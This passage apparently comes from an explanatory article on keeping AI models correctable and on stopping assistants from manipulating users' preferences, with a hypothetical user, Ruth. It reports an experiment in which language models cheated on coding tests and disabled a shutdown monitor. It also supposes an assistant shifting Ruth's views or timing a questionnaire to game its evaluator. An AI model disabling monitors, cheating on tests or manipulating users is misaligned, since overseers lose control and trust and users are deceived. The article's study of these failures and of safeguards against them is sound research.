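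Hudson also tested the idea on three language models using only prompts. The models were given coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and were warned that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed an intention to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time, but this fell to 1 per cent when the prompt included the transformed goal. They still cheated in about 92 per cent of cases. The method made them accept correction without improving the goal that needed correcting, and Hudson notes that an agent of this kind can do a lot of damage before an update arrives.

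It also doesn't discourage interference that doesn't leave the agent worse off, so Hudson advises designers to make sure disrupting an update always does. That could be difficult with Ruth, because the assistant might lose nothing by delivering the questionnaire on a Sunday evening, when she is tired and likely to repeat her old answers.

Both methods leave the assistant with an incentive to change Ruth herself, because each rewards it according to what it could have achieved under its old goal. If keeping her keen on cycling would have raised that amount from 50 to 53, the assistant gets the extra 3 units however she answers her questionnaire. Neither method stops the assistant from influencing her unintentionally.

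### Asking people whether they endorse the change

The designers could show Ruth how her answers have changed and update the evaluator only for the changes she approves. Derek would use this to get out of poetry, but Bob would endorse his conversion. The method assumes that whatever changed someone's preferences did not also impair their judgment of that change.

Her endorsement is also another measurement the assistant can influence, though influencing her may then require it to give up more. If winning her approval takes a further unit, the assistant gives up 3 units in total to gain 2.5, and influencing her is worthwhile only for an assistant that plans more than 70 months ahead.

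If unplanned influence shifts Ruth's preferences by 0.005 a month, she could approve a shift of 0.05 at each of six updates without ever considering the full 0.3. The designers should therefore ask her to compare her current answers with those she gave on day one, as well as with those from the last update.

They could also ask her in advance. *Constructive Alignment* proposes using *meta-preferences*, which are higher-level constraints on the policies a system may follow. These can limit how far the system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs, or specify whether it may set her short-term wants against her longer-term values. On day one, Ruth could say that the assistant's choice of news must not move her political views by more than 0.1. The assistant can't have influenced an answer she gave before she used it. But to enforce the limit, the designers have to estimate how much of her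 change the assistant caused. The limit is also a kind of frozen evaluator that scores changes in Ruth instead of articles, so it can go out of date. If she revises it in year three, the assistant will have had three years to influence the revision.

Requiring approval from both the earlier and the later Ruth would block most manipulation, but it would also block a good deal of help, such as the nudges from Diana's AI trainer, which she would be grateful for only afterwards. Ruth might reasonably require both approvals for influence on her politics but only the later one for influence on her exercise habits.
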